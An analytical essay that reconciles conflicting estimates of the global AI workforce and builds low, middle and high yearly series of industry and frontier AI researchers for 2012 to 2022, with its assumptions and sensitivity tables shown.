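Converting China's share into a headcount requires a world total, and the totals for 2017 to 2020 range from fewer than 10,000 people to more than 1.9 million, a factor of about 190. China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* gives the total behind Tsinghua's percentages as 204,575. After its 2018 count of people with machine-learning skills, Diffbot counted people by job title and found over 290,000, according to insideHPC's *State of Data Science, Engineering & AI Report* (2019).

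| Year | Count | Total | Group counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LinkedIn | over 1.9 million | Members in technical AI roles | LinkedIn profiles |
| 2017 | Tencent | about 300,000 | Company staff, academics and students | Commercial databases and a university ranking |
| 2017 | Tsinghua | 204,575 | People working in AI research | Probably papers and patents |
| 2017 | Element AI | fewer than 10,000 | People active at AI conferences over seven years | Conference records |
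| 2018 | Element AI | 22,064 | Recent PhDs with AI and coding skills | LinkedIn search |
| 2018 | Diffbot | 720,325 | People with machine-learning skills | Public web pages |
| 2019 | Element AI | 36,524 | Self-described specialists with PhDs | LinkedIn search |
| 2019 | Diffbot | over 290,000 | People with relevant job titles | Public web pages |
| 2020 | Element AI | 477,956 | People in technical AI roles | Social media profiles |

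The largest total is also the earliest, so growth in the field can't explain the spread.

### Definitions cause most of the spread

In 2019 Zwetsloot and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the Tencent, Element AI and Diffbot figures and concluded that no single number is correct. An "AI expert" could be a scientist with a PhD who leads a research team or a new engineer who can do coding tasks, and the right group to count depends on the question. They also noted that tools such as TensorFlow had automated parts of the work, so companies could hire engineers who knew less machine learning than the job had required five or ten years earlier. A count of everyone who can build a machine-learning system will grow as the tools get easier to use, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

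Even within Element AI's 2018 report, as BetaKit and IndustryWeek describe it, the figures ranged 17-fold, from about 5,400 people publishing research to at most 90,000 people with AI skills and a PhD from any year. CSET's definitions have also varied. Its 2021 study of the American AI workforce covered occupations with 14 million people, while Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita count only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems.

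People who quoted the totals often overlooked these differences. Roca notes that the European Commission's in-house think tank used the figure of 10,000 experts in March 2018, a month after Element AI replaced it. Roca gives the replacement as 30,000, but Element AI's figure was 22,064.

The sources disagree more about some countries than about the world as a whole. LinkedIn counted over 150,000 AI professionals in India and Element AI counted 386, a gap of almost 400-fold, compared with about 120-fold for China and 94-fold for the United States. Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced a credible estimate of China's AI workforce. Tsinghua's count was already available, but its method was unclear. LinkedIn had poor coverage of China, and Diffbot acknowledged gaps in its own data because much of China's internet is closed to outsiders.

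### When two sources count the same group

Some disagreement remains even when the definitions are similar. LinkedIn in 2017, Diffbot in 2018 and Element AI in 2020 all tried to count people with technical AI skills or jobs, and the highest total is four times the lowest. The 2020 figure is the smallest of the three, although growth should have made it the largest.

Counts of people who have written AI papers seem to agree more closely. Sinick and a co-author reported about 260,000 AI authors in the database Microsoft Academic Search, in a 2014 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on AI risk. Tsinghua's total was 204,575, and Jurowetzki and colleagues found 294,000 people with more than one AI paper. The highest count is only 1.4 times the lowest, but the agreement is partly luck. Adding machine learning, computer vision and language research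 to Sinick's figure raises it to about 620,000, with some people counted more than once. Including people with only one paper raises Jurowetzki and colleagues' figure to 1.17 million.

Estimates of the share of papers with a company author also conflict. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) cites estimates of 20–25% for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2017, 45% for ICML in 2018, and 22.2% for ICML and NeurIPS combined in 2019. The share is unlikely to have doubled in one year and halved the next, so the analysts probably classified papers differently.

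For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched almost 11,000 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and a computer-vision conference for 34 names they treated as industry. The list includes the Vector Institute, a nonprofit in Toronto, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, but leaves out Baidu and OpenAI. They warned readers to rely on the trends rather than the exact numbers.

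The highest estimate is 190 times the lowest. If sources that count the same group can differ by a factor of four, differences in definition account for the remaining factor of nearly 50.

### Converting the counts to industry researchers in 2018

To compare the sources fairly, an analyst has to convert them to the same group. For industry AI researchers, the conversion is:

industry researchers = starting count × company share × research share ÷ share found

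The research share removes engineers, other staff and people who no longer do research. The share found serves the same purpose as recall and coverage in the LinkedIn formula. The results below also adjust counts from other years to 2018, assuming growth of 15% a year, midway between the 11% and 19% growth rates in Element AI's conference data.

| Starting count | Number | Company share | Research share | Share found | Result for 2018 |
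|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2017 | 1,900,000 | 90% | 2% | 75% | 52,000 |
| Tencent's company staff, 2017 | 200,000 | 100% | 2% | 60% | 7,700 |
| Tsinghua, 2017 | 204,575 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 20,000 |
| Element AI's PhDs of any date, 2018 | 90,000 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 23,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | 80% | 2% | 75% | 15,000 |
| Element AI's conference authors, 2018 | 22,400 | 23% | 75% | 35% | 11,000 |
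| Element AI's technical staff, 2020 | 477,956 | 100% | 2% | 75% | 9,600 |

Some of these percentages have evidence behind them and others are guesses.

**Company share.** Tencent separated universities from companies, and Element AI's 2020 total covered talent available to industry, so neither total needs to be reduced to a company share. The 23% for conference authors comes from Python Programming Learning Circle. The 50% for PhDs is close to Miserocchi and colleagues' finding that 53% of the class of 2020 were in industry three years after graduating. Tsinghua's 10% is close to Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding that 11% of researchers had been in industry at some point. The figures for LinkedIn and Diffbot are guesses.

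**Research share.** The table's 2% is between Element AI's 1% for 2020 and the nearly 3% from counting one in twenty of its engineers as researchers. The 75% for company authors allows for research engineers, who made up at least 23% of the GPT-3 paper's authors. Only 25% of company PhD holders count as researchers because most PhD holders at Google, for instance, were software engineers. Tsinghua's 50% is a guess that allows for people who had stopped publishing or had only used AI as a tool.

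**Share found.** LinkedIn's coverage would be about 75% if it reached 80% of researchers outside China and 20% of those in China, who made up about a tenth of the total. The 35% for conference authors comes from the earlier calculation of the share of company researchers who publish in a given year. The 50% for PhDs combines LinkedIn's coverage with an allowance for researchers without one. The 60% figures and the 75% for Diffbot are guesses.

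Google's figures allow a rough check on the 35%. Google had about 580 authors at NeurIPS in 2019. If they were 35% of its researchers, it had about 1,660 researchers, which is within Tencent's range for the company. That is also about 40% of the more than 4,000 machine-learning experts Diffbot found there, according to Xconomy. But Google's researchers also published at other conferences, so the share at NeurIPS alone was probably below 35%, and the total probably above 1,660.

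The starting counts in the table differ 85-fold, but the resulting estimates differ only sevenfold, or threefold without LinkedIn, whose broad group probably contained fewer than 2% researchers. The narrower range is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because four of the seven rows use the same 2% research share, and an error in that share would shift all four estimates in the same direction.

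The research share also affects the answer more than any other assumption. Raising it from 0.5% to 3% increases the Diffbot result sixfold, from 3,800 to 23,000. For conference authors, the share found has the largest effect, and lowering it from 60% to 20% raises the estimate from 6,400 to 19,000 researchers. Varying the company share for the same authors from 20% to 30% gives 9,600 to 14,400. Assuming annual growth of 19% instead of 11% changes a 2017 count by only about 7%.

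The estimate based on conference authors and the 2020 breakdown by role deserve the most weight, since both identify some people as doing research. They give about 10,000, while the median of all seven results is 15,000. A reasonable middle estimate for 2018 is 12,000 industry researchers, with a range of 5,000 to 30,000.

A total far below 5,000 is hard to defend. If 23% of the 15,920 people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019 worked for companies, about 3,700 company staff submitted to that conference alone. Some were engineers or interns, but many other company researchers submitted nothing.

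### What company papers can and can't show

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, reports in its research almanac for 2017 to 2022 that about 7% of AI articles had an author from a private company, compared with 3% of articles in all fields. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles over those six years, with annual output growing 121% from the first year to the last. If growth was steady, about 152,000 articles were published in 2018, of which about 10,600, at 7%, would have had a company author.

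Converting these articles to people requires two more numbers:

company authors = articles × company authors per article ÷ articles per company author

Assuming two company authors per article and 1.5 articles per person gives about 14,000 people. One author per article and two articles per person gives 5,300, while three authors and one article gives 32,000. The cross-check therefore supports the order of magnitude of the 2018 estimate but can't narrow the range.

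Even this support is weak because many of these authors aren't AI researchers. The almanac's later edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 1,834 AI articles from the State Grid Corporation of China, more than the 1,746 from Meta. State Grid runs an electricity network, and its authors probably apply AI more often than they invent new methods. The almanac also omits unpublished research and articles available only in Chinese.

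The share of AI papers involving companies depends on which papers are counted. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that just 15 companies were involved in almost a fifth of the AI papers posted on arXiv in early 2020. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found company affiliations on 44% of a sample of 100 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2022, up from 24% for 2019 to 2021. Companies therefore look several times more important where leading researchers publish than in the literature as a whole.

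A company's presence on a paper is also a poor guide to how many of the paper's authors it employs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had no academic authors. Company staff would be about 9% of all authors if they made up a quarter of the authors on mixed papers, and about 21% if they made up three-quarters. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* got similar results when it classified papers by the majority of their authors, which suggests that company staff often outnumbered academics on the mixed papers in its sample.

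Changes in the share over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year from 2015 to 2019, while the share with only company authors barely changed. Companies may have hired more researchers, or the same researchers may have worked with more professors and interns.

More recent data don't settle the question. In *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, Poleg uses publication data up to 2025 and finds company researchers on only a small minority of AI papers, but warns that missing or revised affiliations can change the shares for past years.

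### A yearly series for 2012 to 2022

No published source counts industry researchers every year, so the series below is original arithmetic based on a few anchor points.

MIRI's survey provides the best basis for a 2012 estimate. Sinick and a co-author cited official figures of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States, and estimated that AI made up about 10% of computer science. That gives about 2,670 American AI researchers. If half of them worked for companies, and the United States had half the world's industry AI researchers, the world total for industry was also about 2,670.

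The 10% share is uncertain. AI accounted for 8% of computer-science journals, 9% of US National Science Foundation funding and 13% of Turing Awards. Its share of publications was about 20% when Sinick included related subjects such as computer vision. Using 20% doubles the estimate to about 5,300. If only a quarter of American AI researchers worked for companies, the 10% figure gives about 1,300. The series therefore starts at 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000.

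Conference records can't establish the industry headcount in 2012, because the AAAI conference that year had only about 380 authors in total. They are more useful for estimating growth. AAAI's author count rose by about 21% a year until 2015.

From 2012 to 2018, the three versions grow at a steady rate, reaching 5,000, 12,000 and 30,000 researchers. They then grow by 20% a year, which is between the 17% annual growth in AI articles in ETO's data and the 27% growth in machine-learning researchers that Page and Heston found at five large companies from 2019 to 2020. MacroPolo's count of NeurIPS papers grew by 23% a year from 2019 to 2022.

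Estimates of the number of frontier researchers are based mainly on staff figures from DeepMind and OpenAI. Filling the gaps between their disclosures gives about 885 staff at the two labs in 2018 and 1,435 in 2022, assuming DeepMind had 1,100 by then. The low estimate counts only these labs and assumes that 23% of their staff were frontier researchers, which is the share of Baidu's AI group that worked in its research lab. The middle estimate assumes that half were, and that other companies had as many frontier researchers as the two labs combined in 2018 and twice as many in 2022. The high estimate assumes that 80% were, and that other companies had three times as many as the two labs in 2018 and five times as many in 2022.

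The frontier figures for 2012 are guesses. The frontier lab headcounts that Whitfill and Wu used begin in 2014, and AlexNet, the best-known system of 2012, came from a university.

| Year | All industry: low | All industry: middle | All industry: high | Frontier: low | Frontier: middle | Frontier: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 2013 | 1,800 | 3,800 | 7,800 | 16 | 80 | 310 |
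| 2014 | 2,200 | 4,800 | 10,000 | 27 | 130 | 480 |
| 2015 | 2,700 | 6,000 | 13,000 | 45 | 210 | 750 |
| 2016 | 3,300 | 7,600 | 18,000 | 74 | 340 | 1,200 |
| 2017 | 4,100 | 9,500 | 23,000 | 120 | 560 | 1,800 |
| 2018 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 200 | 900 | 2,800 |
| 2019 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 36,000 | 230 | 1,100 | 3,500 |
| 2020 | 7,200 | 17,000 | 43,000 | 260 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2021 | 8,600 | 21,000 | 52,000 | 290 | 1,800 | 5,500 |
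| 2022 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 62,000 | 330 | 2,200 | 6,900 |
| Researcher-years | 47,000 | 110,000 | 270,000 | 1,400 | 7,600 | 24,000 |
| Average growth per year | 21% | 24% | 26% | 42% | 46% | 42% |

The researcher-year totals are calculated as if everyone worked full-time. The high total is nearly six times the low one for all industry researchers and 17 times for frontier work, so the frontier estimates are much less certain.

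Element AI's conference data give some support to the middle frontier figure for 2018. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* says that about 4,000 of the 22,400 conference authors did research with a notable impact on the AI industry. If 23% of those 4,000 worked for companies, that gives about 920 industry researchers, close to the 900 in the table. However, high-impact research isn't the same as frontier work. Company papers are also cited more often, so the company share of this group was probably above 23%.

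### Is growth better established than level?

Growth is better established, but the margin is smaller than the annual rates suggest. The rates in the series are similar partly because all three versions assume the same growth after 2018. Direct measurements vary more:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI authors | 2012 to 2015 | 21% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences | 2015 to 2018 | 11% |
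| AI articles | 2017 to 2022 | 17% |
| Machine-learning researchers at five companies | 2019 to 2020 | 27% |
| NeurIPS papers | 2019 to 2022 | 23% |

Over ten years, the workforce would grow 2.8-fold at 11% a year and 10.9-fold at 27%, so the decade's total growth is uncertain by a factor of about four, compared with six for the 2018 headcount. Only one of the five measures covers company researchers alone, and it covers a single year. The others include academics, so they would understate growth in industry if companies' share of researchers was rising.

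Uncertainty about growth has surprisingly little effect on the total amount of research, provided the 2018 headcount is right:

| Change to the middle series | Researcher-years | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 110,000 | |
| Half as many researchers in 2012, same number in 2018 | 101,000 | −8% |
| Twice as many researchers in 2012, same number in 2018 | 123,000 | +12% |
| Growth of 11% every year, same number in 2018 | 113,000 | +3% |
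| Growth of 27% every year, same number in 2018 | 119,000 | +8% |
| Half as many researchers in every year | 55,000 | −50% |
| Twice as many researchers in every year | 219,000 | +100% |
| Research engineers included | 255,000 | +133% |

With the 2018 headcount fixed, faster growth means more researchers after 2018 but fewer before it, so the total number of researcher-years changes little. The growth rate matters much more if the estimate starts from 2012. Starting from 3,000 researchers, growth of 15% a year gives about 65,000 researcher-years, while 30% gives about 146,000. A good count from late in the decade is therefore much more useful than one from the beginning.

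The calculation with engineers uses the earlier example's ratios of one research engineer for every two researchers in 2012 and two engineers for every researcher in 2022. Including engineers also raises average growth from 24% to 32% a year. None of the sources tracks the ratio of engineers to researchers over the decade.
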